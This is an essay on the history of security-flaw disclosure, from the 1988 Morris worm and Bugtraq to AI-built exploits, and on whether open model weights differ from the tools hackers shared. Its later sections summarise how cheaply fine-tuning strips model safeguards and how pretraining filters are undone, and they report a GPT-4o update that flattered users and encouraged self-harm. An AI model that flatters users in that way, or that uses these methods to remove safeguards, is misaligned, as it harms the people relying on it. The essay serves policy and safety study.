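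Disconnecting sometimes backfired. At 3:34 on Thursday morning Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, anonymously posted three steps that would have stopped the worm, including the first public mention of the flaw in finger. One of the machines that should have passed the message on was out of service because of the worm, so the warning didn't reach MIT until Saturday morning, when almost everyone had already worked out the answer independently.

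Failing to share information did similar damage. On Thursday afternoon, staff at Purdue found that machines with the new sendmail fix were infected again. According to Spafford, people at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than twelve hours that the fix was not enough, but had never announced it. Edward Wang of Berkeley had worked out the worm's finger attack at about eight that morning and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until that night.

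Secrecy about Unix would probably not have prevented the attack either. Eichin and Rochlis pointed out that Morris had contributed to computer security and was "by any definition an insider", so restrictions on source code would not have stopped him. Spafford feared that such restrictions would shrink the pool of people able to help next time. These are good arguments for letting people read the source code of the systems they use, but they do not settle whether to release the worm's source code, because defenders had repaired the holes without it and the MIT team worried about outsiders less skilled than Morris.

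Some evidence on the other side involves Morris's father. In 1984 he and a colleague, Fred Grampp, published a paper on Unix security that warned of "a fine line" between helping administrators and "providing a cookbook for bad guys." It explained that people often used their account name, written forwards, backwards or twice over, as their password, and the worm tried all three. Seeley believed that the younger Morris had drawn on the paper, and called this "a troubling thought" because his own paper might be put to the same use.

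The same warning had been public for four years, and many administrators had done nothing. Keeping the advice private might not have worked better. Several people had told Berkeley that sendmail's testing mode was on by default, and that was still the default in the next version of Berkeley Unix. In the following decade, the main argument about disclosure was whether public warnings get flaws fixed faster than private ones.

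### A virus whose code was printed

The MIT team predicted that people would alter the worm if they had its code, but the team withheld the code, so the prediction went untested. Vienna, a real virus for personal computers, provides a rough test because its code was published. Ralf Burger, a German programmer, had handed out a demonstration virus at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 1986. The following year he published a book about viruses, which appeared in English as *Computer Viruses: A High-Tech Disease* and contained a full disassembly of Vienna.

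The Vienna virus was only 648 bytes long. It attached itself to programs on DOS computers and damaged about one in eight of those it reached, so that starting them restarted the computer. Alan Solomon, an antivirus developer, wrote in a history of PC viruses that the printed version had a few changes to make it less infectious, and had blanks in place of the instruction to restart. Damaged programs now froze the computer instead, which Solomon thought was little better.

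One of the variants that followed, Lisbon, appeared in Portugal in 1989 and was close to what the MIT team had feared. Without needing much skill, somebody had shifted parts of the code slightly so that antivirus programs would miss it, and had changed the damage so that it wrote "@AIDS" over the beginning of a file. Another variant, Ghostballs, appeared in Iceland the same year and could also plant a second virus on floppy disks.

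In 1990, Mark Washburn, an American programmer, used Burger's listing to make a much more ambitious variant called 1260. It encrypted itself differently each time it spread, which defeated programs that searched for a fixed series of bytes. Washburn wanted to show antivirus companies that this method was inadequate. He was right, but he also showed other virus writers how to get around it.

The prediction therefore came true, although it is hard to say how much of this the book caused. Vienna was already spreading when Burger printed it, and a competent programmer who caught a copy could have disassembled it, as Seeley said of the worm. Except for Washburn's, the variants could have come from either the book or a disassembled copy.

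Vienna also casts some doubt on the MIT team's view that a disassembly is harmless. The worm was a large program whose disassembly would have baffled most people, but Vienna's was short enough for an amateur to follow, alter and reassemble. The MIT team could also wait for manufacturers to close particular holes, whereas no patch would have made Burger's listing safe to print a few months later, because DOS let any program modify any other.

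## When does publishing a security flaw help defenders more than attackers?

Within weeks of the 1988 worm, the Pentagon's research agency set up a permanent emergency centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, much as the Baltimore meeting had recommended. CERT replaced the improvised phone calls and mailing lists of that November with a routine. People reported flaws to it privately, it passed the reports to manufacturers, and it usually published a short advisory once a patch was ready. Administrators soon complained that the advisories told them too little.

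### From CERT to Bugtraq

Many versions of Unix shared old code from Berkeley, so a flaw in one was often present in others. In April 1994 a correspondent using the name der Mouse pointed out that CERT named the faulty program in its advisories and listed the manufacturers that had repaired it, but never mentioned where the flaw came from. People who ran any other version could not tell whether they were at risk. Corey (1994) agreed in *Pro Disclosure* and wrote that the advisories often left him wondering what the bug was.

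People with good connections could learn more. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, people had secretly traded details of flaws long before CERT existed. They could protect their own machines early, while everyone else relied on them not to leak the details.

The Bugtraq mailing list, which Scott Chasin started in 1993, opened this discussion to anyone who subscribed. Its principle became known as full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw in detail to everyone at once, whether or not a patch exists. Chasin (1995), in *Message from the moderator*, said the list covered security holes in Unix, "what they are, how to exploit, and what to do to fix them." That May, Chasin (1995), in *From the moderator*, counted 2,500 subscribers and invited them to post both patches and exploits, which are working programs or methods that use a flaw to attack a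 system. He insisted that the list was not about breaking into computers, but he could not know how subscribers used the exploits.

Some Bugtraq subscribers valued CERT too. Simmons (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, thought having CERT was better than not having it, and that it did a different job from Bugtraq. He also endorsed the view that once many people are exploiting a bug, hiding it from administrators is "seriously irresponsible, destructive behavior." This is a good argument for disclosing flaws that intruders already use. Chasin's rules also covered flaws that nobody had yet exploited, and disclosing those needs a different defence.

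In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned the computers on a network for known weaknesses and listed what it found. Administrators and intruders could both use it to check hundreds of machines. Newspapers compared the release to handing out guns, but the predicted wave of break-ins did not come. A reader of the security blog flyingpenguin pointed out that SATAN automated checks for flaws that CERT had already made public.

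SATAN made it easier for unskilled people to find a victim, and the MIT team had a similar worry about the worm's code. But SATAN reported weaknesses without breaking into anything, and an administrator who ran it before an attacker did could fix most of what it found.

### Arguments for and against full disclosure

Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, made the case for the Bugtraq mailing list after its first six years. He was not neutral, having co-founded the company that ran it. His best argument was that the honest person who reports a flaw may not be the first to find it. Intruders sometimes had an exploit for months or years before the manufacturer heard of the problem, and other exploits surfaced while the manufacturer was still working on a patch. Telling users about a flaw at least lets them switch off a faulty program they would otherwise leave running.

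Critics replied that overworked administrators could not keep up with the warnings, so publication mostly helped attackers. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a campaign to end all publication of exploits, which argued that unskilled "script kiddies" used exploits from Bugtraq to break into systems and that security companies profited from the resulting fear. The complaint was fair about exploits, but secrecy would also have helped skilled intruders, because their own exploits would have kept working.

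Rauch conceded that full disclosure gave dangerous code to irresponsible people, but he argued that nobody can know how much damage a flaw would have done if it had stayed secret. He also described a then-recent exploit for Microsoft's IIS web server. Millions of machines were vulnerable when it came out, but intruders attacked relatively few. One mild outcome is weak evidence, and the uncertainty about what secrecy would have led to weakens his case as much as his critics'.

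Later evidence weakens his claim about education. He wrote that public discussion had taught programmers to avoid buffer overruns, the kind of flaw the worm exploited in finger, and that new exploits of this kind had slowed from ten a week to a trickle. But *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) lists a buffer overrun in Windows from 2010 among the flaws targeted by secret attacks.

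Security researchers still make a version of Rauch's main argument. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, stress that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and that hiding it does not stop attackers from finding it. They object mainly to relying on secrecy, though they accept that it can make a system harder to attack. They also report that their field generally prefers to tell the manufacturer first, so full disclosure in Bugtraq's sense is no longer the usual practice.

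### Deadlines

The usual practice now is coordinated disclosure, which means publishing a flaw after a fix or a deadline. In October 2000, CERT, by then calling itself CERT/CC, adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches or workarounds" (CERT/CC, 2000).

CERT/CC gave a practical reason for publishing flaws even without a patch. Researchers who did not expect responsible publication often felt they had to go public themselves to force the manufacturer to act, and they often included a working exploit. CERT/CC would publish sooner if attackers were already using a flaw, and later if the repair meant changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. It still refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, few people benefited from them compared with the number harmed by malicious users. This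 policy turned the MIT team's distinction between explaining the worm and releasing its code into a general rule.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, first tried coordinated disclosure without deadlines, but was concerned that patches took too long. It then gave manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,629 flaws that manufacturers had fixed within that time, 238 that they had fixed during a 14-day grace period, and only 60 that the team had published without a patch. These counts show that Google rarely had to carry out its threat to publish, though they don't show how much faster manufacturers became.

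Google later added 30 days for users to install a patch before it published the details. In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, Google would name the affected product and the date the deadline expired. This gives companies that build on the product time to prepare, while attackers learn little beyond which product has a flaw.

### An example with 10,000 machines

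In a hypothetical case, a flaw affects 10,000 machines and the manufacturer has a patch. If the manufacturer releases the patch quietly, 20 percent of owners install it and 8,000 machines remain exposed. If somebody also publishes the flaw, 60 percent install the patch and 4,000 machines remain exposed.

Suppose also that few intruders know about the flaw at first, and that they break into 1 percent of the exposed machines. After publication, more intruders know and they break into 5 percent, so break-ins rise from 80 to 200. But if intruders already knew about the flaw and were breaking into 5 percent before publication, publishing it cuts break-ins from 400 to 200.

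| Situation | Break-ins if kept quiet | Break-ins if published |
|---|---|---|
| Patch exists, few intruders know | 8,000 × 1% = 80 | 4,000 × 5% = 200 |
| Patch exists, intruders already know | 8,000 × 5% = 400 | 4,000 × 5% = 200 |
| No patch, few intruders know | 10,000 × 1% = 100 | 10,000 × 5% = 500 |
| No patch, intruders already know | 10,000 × 5% = 500 | 10,000 × 5% = 500 |

When a patch is available, publishing the flaw halves the number of exposed machines, so it reduces break-ins if the attack rate less than doubles. If the rate after publication is 5 percent, publishing reduces break-ins only if the rate beforehand was above 2.5 percent.

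If owners have neither a patch nor another defence, publication protects nobody. It does great harm if few intruders already knew about the flaw and makes no difference if they all did. A warning can help if owners are able to switch off the faulty program. If it led the owners of 1,000 machines to do so, break-ins would fall from 500 to 450 if intruders already knew about the flaw, but would still rise from 100 to 450 if few did.

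The example treats each flaw separately, so it leaves out an important benefit. Publishing one flaw might cause 120 extra break-ins and still be worthwhile if the fear of publication made manufacturers fix many other flaws sooner.

### What researchers have measured

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to measure how publication and patches change the rate of attack. They used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers on which attacks are easy to recognise because there are no legitimate users. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period, they classed each flaw as secret, published without a patch, or patched.

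In Arora and colleagues' simplest comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, with a standard error of 0.33. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public removed 0.48, with a standard error of 0.24. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw added 0.25, but the standard error was 0.20, so the true effect could have been zero. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days after if there was one. The researchers concluded that information in the patches helped attackers build exploits.

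These results are weaker than they look. Attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws. Three of the eight comparisons between periods account for nearly all of the 0.74, and the largest of the three mostly reflects a sudden drop in attacks on secret flaws. The estimated effect of a patch also depends on the method. When the researchers compared each flaw with itself over time, patching a published flaw was associated with 0.17 more attacks a day, but again with fewer attacks once they also accounted for the age of the flaw and the patch.

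All three analyses found that publication increases attacks, which makes this finding more consistent. But the honeypots recorded attempts, not successful break-ins on ordinary machines, and could not show how many owners had protected themselves in response.

In research first presented in 2012, Bilge and Dumitras used records that the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million Windows machines whose owners had agreed to share the data. They took malicious files that exploited known flaws and searched the records for each file's first download. If that download came before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack, meaning an attack on a flaw that nobody has yet disclosed.

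They found 18 such flaws, and nobody had previously known that 11 of them had been used in zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and one lasted 30 months. This supports Rauch's claim that intruders could have an exploit for months or years before the public heard of the flaw.

But most of these secret attacks were small. Before disclosure, exploits for 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. Afterwards the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times, and Symantec recorded 183 to 85,000 more variants of the malicious files each day. Some of these may have been the same exploit repackaged, though Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this explained the whole increase.

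That increase is far more than the doubling that would cancel the benefit of publication in the example. The comparison is rough, because a count of malicious files is not a count of break-ins, and many of the later attacks must have hit machines that owners had already patched. The victims may also have changed. A secret exploit is valuable, so attackers tend to save it for chosen targets, who may lose much more than an ordinary user. The Conficker worm was one exception, infecting about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone disclosed the flaw it used.

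Neither study shows how often someone else would have found a flaw that its first finder kept secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used rare data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 to check how many of the underlying flaws other people had found and made public. The typical share was 0.87 percent within 90 days and 5.7 percent within a year, but it reached 40 percent when they treated all 14 years as one period. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

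These figures weaken the argument that someone else will soon find a flaw anyway. They also suggest that a 90-day deadline carries little risk, since others had published fewer than one flaw in a hundred in that time. But Ablon and Bogart could count only discoveries that became public. Their data would have missed any intruder or foreign spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet, so the true overlap may have been higher.

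They thought the results could support either side in the debate about whether governments should keep flaws secret for their own use. If few other people will find a flaw, disclosing it protects users from few attackers. But someone who thinks it would be disastrous for an adversary to find the flaw may not accept even a small chance of that.

### How AI has changed the timing

Attackers were getting faster before AI played much of a part. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) put the latest average at about minus seven days, meaning that attackers were exploiting flaws about a week before the patch came out. Kutscher did not consider AI the direct cause of the breaches of 2025.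 The average covers only flaws that attackers used, so most flaws may still go unexploited. But it suggests that intruders often know about the most important ones first.

AI has since made it much quicker to build an exploit from a patch. In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested this at Anthropic by giving AI models 18 recent patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, used 14 of the patches to crash the unpatched program. It turned eight into working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. These fixes had been visible in Firefox's public source code for a median of 19 days before users received them in a new release.

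The researchers repeated the test with 21 patches for Windows, whose source code is not public. The model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Even with Microsoft's automatic update service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90 percent of an organisation's devices. By comparison, the exploit builders in RAND's data needed a median of 22 days after finding a flaw.

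The test covered only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against one component outside the full browser, and the Windows exploits required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine. A real attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Their next-best model produced only two Firefox exploits and none for Windows. But in the test, AI removed much of the delay that used to protect people who installed patches late.

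An AI model that can write an exploit from a patch also weakens the distinction between explanation and code that the MIT team and CERT/CC relied on. Anyone who can use the model needs much less programming skill, so withholding exploit code gains defenders less time than it used to.

If AI helps many more intruders work out what a patch fixes, the case for a loud warning once the patch is out becomes stronger. In the 10,000-machine example, the quiet patch led to only 80 break-ins because few intruders noticed what it fixed. If many more did, the attack rate would rise to 5 percent even without publication, and a quiet patch would lead to 400 break-ins, compared with 200 after a public warning.

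Deciding what to do before there is a patch is harder. Stanley (2026) coordinates security fixes for large open-source projects that keep a flaw secret for at most 90 days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, he wrote that a flood of reports had left their processes "bursting at the seams." In an earlier message, which Tarreau (2026) quoted in the same discussion, Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw that someone had found with AI. He would then "give up trying to pretend there's any point to working it under embargo."

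If he is right, RAND's low rediscovery rates, which date from before 2016, no longer apply to such flaws. But publishing at once would still reveal the flaw to people who had not looked for it, and they could now build an exploit in hours. Another participant, Lucas Holt, asked that anyone who goes public at least include a possible patch made with AI, and Stanley agreed. This is sensible advice, because a shorter period of secrecy helps users only if a repair also arrives sooner.

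### When a fix is missing or slow to spread

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, developed a general account of when publication reduces misuse. The effect of publication depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and partly on whether they can understand and use it.

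Publication therefore helps moderately skilled attackers most, because the most skilled would have found the knowledge without help and the least skilled can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code extends the zone to people with very little skill, while a theoretical paper helps only those who can turn it into a working attack.

Defenders also gain little from publication if they already knew about the flaw or cannot use the information. The benefit depends on how many more people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to distribute. For example, a company can repair its own website at once, but it cannot replace the locks in its customers' buildings.

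Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes, so Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is the right test for a general rule such as CERT/CC's deadline, but it is less useful for measuring the effect of a single release, because another researcher may in fact be about to publish.

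By these standards, software flaws are unusually well suited to publication. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in mechanical locks that a computer security researcher published in 2003. Many large buildings have a master key that opens every door, and he showed how someone with one ordinary key could work out the master key's shape. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. AT&T had faced a similar problem with blue boxes.

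In other fields, there may be no remedy. Some viruses have no vaccine, so instructions for making such a virus could help an attacker without helping doctors protect people. Likewise, a design for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone improve bomb shelters. In such cases, publication has the effect shown in the last two rows of the table, and the strongest argument for it is that attackers may already have known the information.

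Some researchers who published text generators had justified openness with arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing a year after OpenAI began its staged release of the language model GPT-2, thought those arguments suited AI less well, because misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that a software update can't remove.

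Programs that detect AI output are only a partial remedy. The developers of Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, found that when they filtered out the articles their detector could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to catch. Checking telephone calls for artificial voices might require surveilling the calls, and would sometimes flag real people by mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

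They based this conclusion on examples rather than measured rates of attack, and it is strongest for deception. Xiao and colleagues tested AI-written exploits that target software, which people can patch. But each patch removes only one flaw, and an attacker who has the model can use it to look for the next.

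## How do model weights differ from what the hackers shared?

Unlike an exploit, a model that can write exploits can also do many harmless jobs. The table compares a model's weights with four things that earlier hackers shared, withheld or had to deal with.

| | Program in the MIT drawer | Telephone tones | M-209 method | Worm's decompiled code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work as it stands? | Yes | Yes, with something to play them | Yes, as a program, on long messages | Yes, once compiled, on unrepaired machines | Yes, with software to run them |
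| Can people read and repair it? | Yes | They can read it, and it needs no repair | Yes, if they know statistics | Yes, if they can program | They can alter it, but can read very little of it |
| Does a fix reach existing copies? | Only if users take the new version | No, but new signalling makes every copy useless | No, but new machines protect new messages | No, but patches close the same holes to every copy | No, and no single repair elsewhere makes them harmless |
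| What does it cost to recreate independently? | Some of a programmer's time | Years of tinkering, or half a day with Bell's journal | Several years of part-time expert work | A night to a week, with a captured copy | More money, data and computing power than most people have |
| What equipment does its use need? | A rare computer | A telephone and a cheap box | A computer | A computer on the network | A personal computer for small models, costly chips for large ones |
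| How many purposes does it serve? | One | A few, all on the telephone network | One | One, though easily altered | Very many |

Nobody could take back any of the five once other people had copies. This mattered less than it might have for the tones and the worm, because defenders could repair the system under attack. A model can be used against many targets. One person might use it to search software for flaws, another to write fraudulent letters and a third to ask about poisons. Each misuse needs its own defence from different people.

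Secrecy works better for model weights than it did for the 1988 worm because weights are expensive to recreate. Every infected site had a copy of the worm to take apart, but users of a closed model have no copy of its weights. Its developer can therefore keep the weights scarce, at least until another developer publishes a comparable model. But secrecy also has a greater downside than it did in 1988, because many people have an honest use for a capable model and few had one for a working worm.

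### Copies that nobody can call back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have changed the copies people already had.

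A company that keeps a model's weights closed can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of open weights. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the paper with Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI's commercial interest in open weights makes the admission more persuasive. Irreversibility is a reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, though waiting also withholds the model from everyone who would have used it well.

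Tse and colleagues also point out that a fix for an open-weight model works only if the people who build on the model adopt it. Many administrators were slow to install patches in 1988 too, but they had some reason to protect their own machines. Someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to keep the old version, so the people who adopt improved safeguards are mainly those who would not have misused the model anyway.

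Permanence has advantages for honest users. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note that a model on a user's own machine stays the same, while a company can change a closed model without notice. A laboratory that has spent months testing one version can keep using it.

### How little it costs to weaken safeguards

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests only after its main training. Rathi and Radford (2026) explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that this protection is weak because the later training does not remove the unwanted abilities, so people can still bring them out by clever questioning or fine-tuning.

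Fine-tuning away the safety features of one version of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200 and left its performance intact, according to *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). That version had 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers in a model. Altering it took far less money and knowledge than training a new model would have.

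Later models still have this problem. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special defences against tampering. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised this score above 0.74 while lowering the model's result on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth. The general knowledge test matters because a damaged model may agree to help with anything but be unable to do so. The results show that the safeguards failed, but not how much real harm the answers could cause.

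Developers of defences against hostile fine-tuning often report better results than outsiders can reproduce. Casper and colleagues found papers that claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers tested such defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

Fine-tuning still requires some skill, but only one person needs to have it. The MIT team withheld the worm's code from people who could not have rebuilt it. With model weights, Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of language models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

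Users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records may therefore need to test the model's safety again.

People also talk closed models out of refusing, but the provider can then close their accounts. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off any separate filter that came with it.

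### Why reading weights is not like reading code

Bill Sommerfeld could find the flaw in finger by reading its source code because programmers had written it in a language other people could read. Training produces a model's weights, and nobody can decompile a large model the way a few programmers decompiled the worm overnight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal activity how it produces its answers. It concludes that current methods "explain only a fraction of model behaviour".

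Careful researchers have misunderstood even small networks. Barez and colleagues describe networks that had learned a narrow kind of algebra. One team published an explanation of how the networks did it in 2023, another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both had missed something. Larger models are also hard to study because of the computing required. Preparing one kind of detailed analysis for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the largest models have many times more parameters.

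These limits make it especially hard to show that a model is safe. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which researchers examine 30 percent of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception. There could still be one in the other 70 percent. A programmer can also overlook a flaw in source code, but knows which lines nobody has checked.

Access to the weights is still useful. In one experiment, researchers trained models to behave badly in ways that standard tests would miss, and others later detected this behaviour from the models' internal activity. Researchers can also edit particular facts in a model, though people can use the same methods to insert falsehoods. Early methods damaged the model's other abilities, but newer ones do much less damage. For now, someone who downloads a model can change its behaviour much more easily than they can find out what causes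 it.

### Who can run a large model

A teenager could build a blue box from cheap parts, but running the largest models takes expensive equipment. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek v3, then one of the best open-weight models, required eight Nvidia H200 chips. At about $32,000 each, the chips cost about $256,000, not including the servers. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needed chips worth at least $200,000, even when compressed to use less memory.

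Few people could afford to buy the chips, but others could rent machines, even for just an afternoon. Solaiman and colleagues note that renting is often the more accessible choice. Developers also make small models that imitate large ones, a process called distillation. A distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 model with 8 billion parameters could run on a personal computer. It was less capable than the original, so it does not show that everyone could run the best models at home.

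Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, because fine-tuning and running them takes substantial computing power and expertise. This reasonably describes who can alter such a model, but describes less well who can use it. A group that has removed the safeguards can rent machines and offer the altered model as a service to customers, who then need neither the computing power nor the expertise.

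### How far Levy's reason carries over

Levy's practical case for free information was that it helps people repair things and saves them from redoing finished work. The second point applies even more strongly to weights than to the tools the hackers shared, because a good programmer could have rewritten a routine for the TX-0, but hardly anyone can afford to train a large model.

Downloaded weights let a small group adapt a model to a language or profession that the big developers neglect. Tse and colleagues also mention the benefits for people without reliable internet and for organisations whose sensitive data must stay on their own premises. NTIA gives the example of security firms, which can use such models to look for attacks without sending their data to another company.

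Users can add safeguards as well as remove them. In another of NTIA's examples, a company that builds an online therapy chatbot could add filters against harmful mental health advice. The original developer might never have thought of such filters, because it was making a model for everyone.

Outside researchers also gain a great deal from published weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time. Hossain and colleagues could show how easily safeguards fail only because others had published the weights they tested, which anyone citing their results as a reason to withhold weights should acknowledge.

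Open models can also expose faults in closed ones. NTIA reports that a method for bypassing Llama 2's safeguards worked on GPT-4 and Claude too. Attackers could use the method, but the makers of the closed models could respond and protect all their users at once. Meta could not do this for copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

Levy's argument is weakest when applied to fixing flaws. When Jenson posted his shorter routine at MIT, the other hackers could see why it was better and had every reason to use it. Hall and colleagues cite a caveat from the security expert Bruce Schneier that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Many people study open weights, but when they find a dangerous behaviour, they usually cannot identify which weights cause it, and the people most likely to exploit it will not install a fix.

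Most of these benefits do not depend on a model's most dangerous knowledge. A hospital, for example, could summarize its records with a model that cannot help anyone make biological weapons. If developers could leave such knowledge out, they could publish a useful model at much less risk. They would have to do this before release, since they cannot control the weights afterwards.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

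O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They first searched the training documents for terms from a list related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. A milder filter passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

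The researchers then asked the models harmless biology questions that experts had written as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered one, but about as well on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on roughly 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, so an honest user is unlikely to do so by accident.

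O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding suitable text. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

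Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable text could undo the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Their own experiments, which involved the UK AI Security Institute, used models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of such proteins, but about as good with others. Restoring the lost performance of the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79 in computing time. The missing data may also be easier to find in this field, because the researchers took their sequences from a standard public database.

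Filtering is also less effective when the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. An additional safeguard reduced this effect, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filtered model would still add little danger, because a person who can find the right document can also read it. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding and using specialist information, and a model that knows the subject may have the same advantage over one that does not. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this on large models.

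Filtering also suits some dangers much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering suits hacking, because attack and defence require much the same knowledge. Removing everything useful for writing exploits would probably also make the model worse at finding and fixing flaws. Filtering can fail even in a suitable field, perhaps because of how developers carry it out. Casper and colleagues mention that one team found it ineffective in gpt-oss.

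Rathi and Radford later tried to filter more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless page could stay in the training data without its few unwanted phrases. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power by a factor of about 30.

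The figure of 7,000 describes how much the model failed to learn in the first place, not how well it resists tampering. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the model on medical text, restoring its knowledge took about 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method of making a finished model forget. That is a real improvement, but far smaller than the 7,000 figure.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi went further by training against the unwanted subject. They removed medical documents from the training data and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, used some of those documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting them. At about 1 billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on medical papers, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The ratio between the two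 grew with model size, from about 3 for the smallest to 20 for the largest, although they changed some settings for the largest. The method also made the models somewhat worse at the neighbouring subject of biology.

This protection is still weak in absolute terms. The model had trained on about 20 billion tokens, so an attacker could restore its understanding of medical papers with about a hundredth of 1 percent as much text. The model still did worse than the filtered model on medical questions, even after longer fine-tuning, so the attack did not restore everything at once. The 2.09 million tokens also cannot be compared directly with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used models of different sizes and measured knowledge differently.

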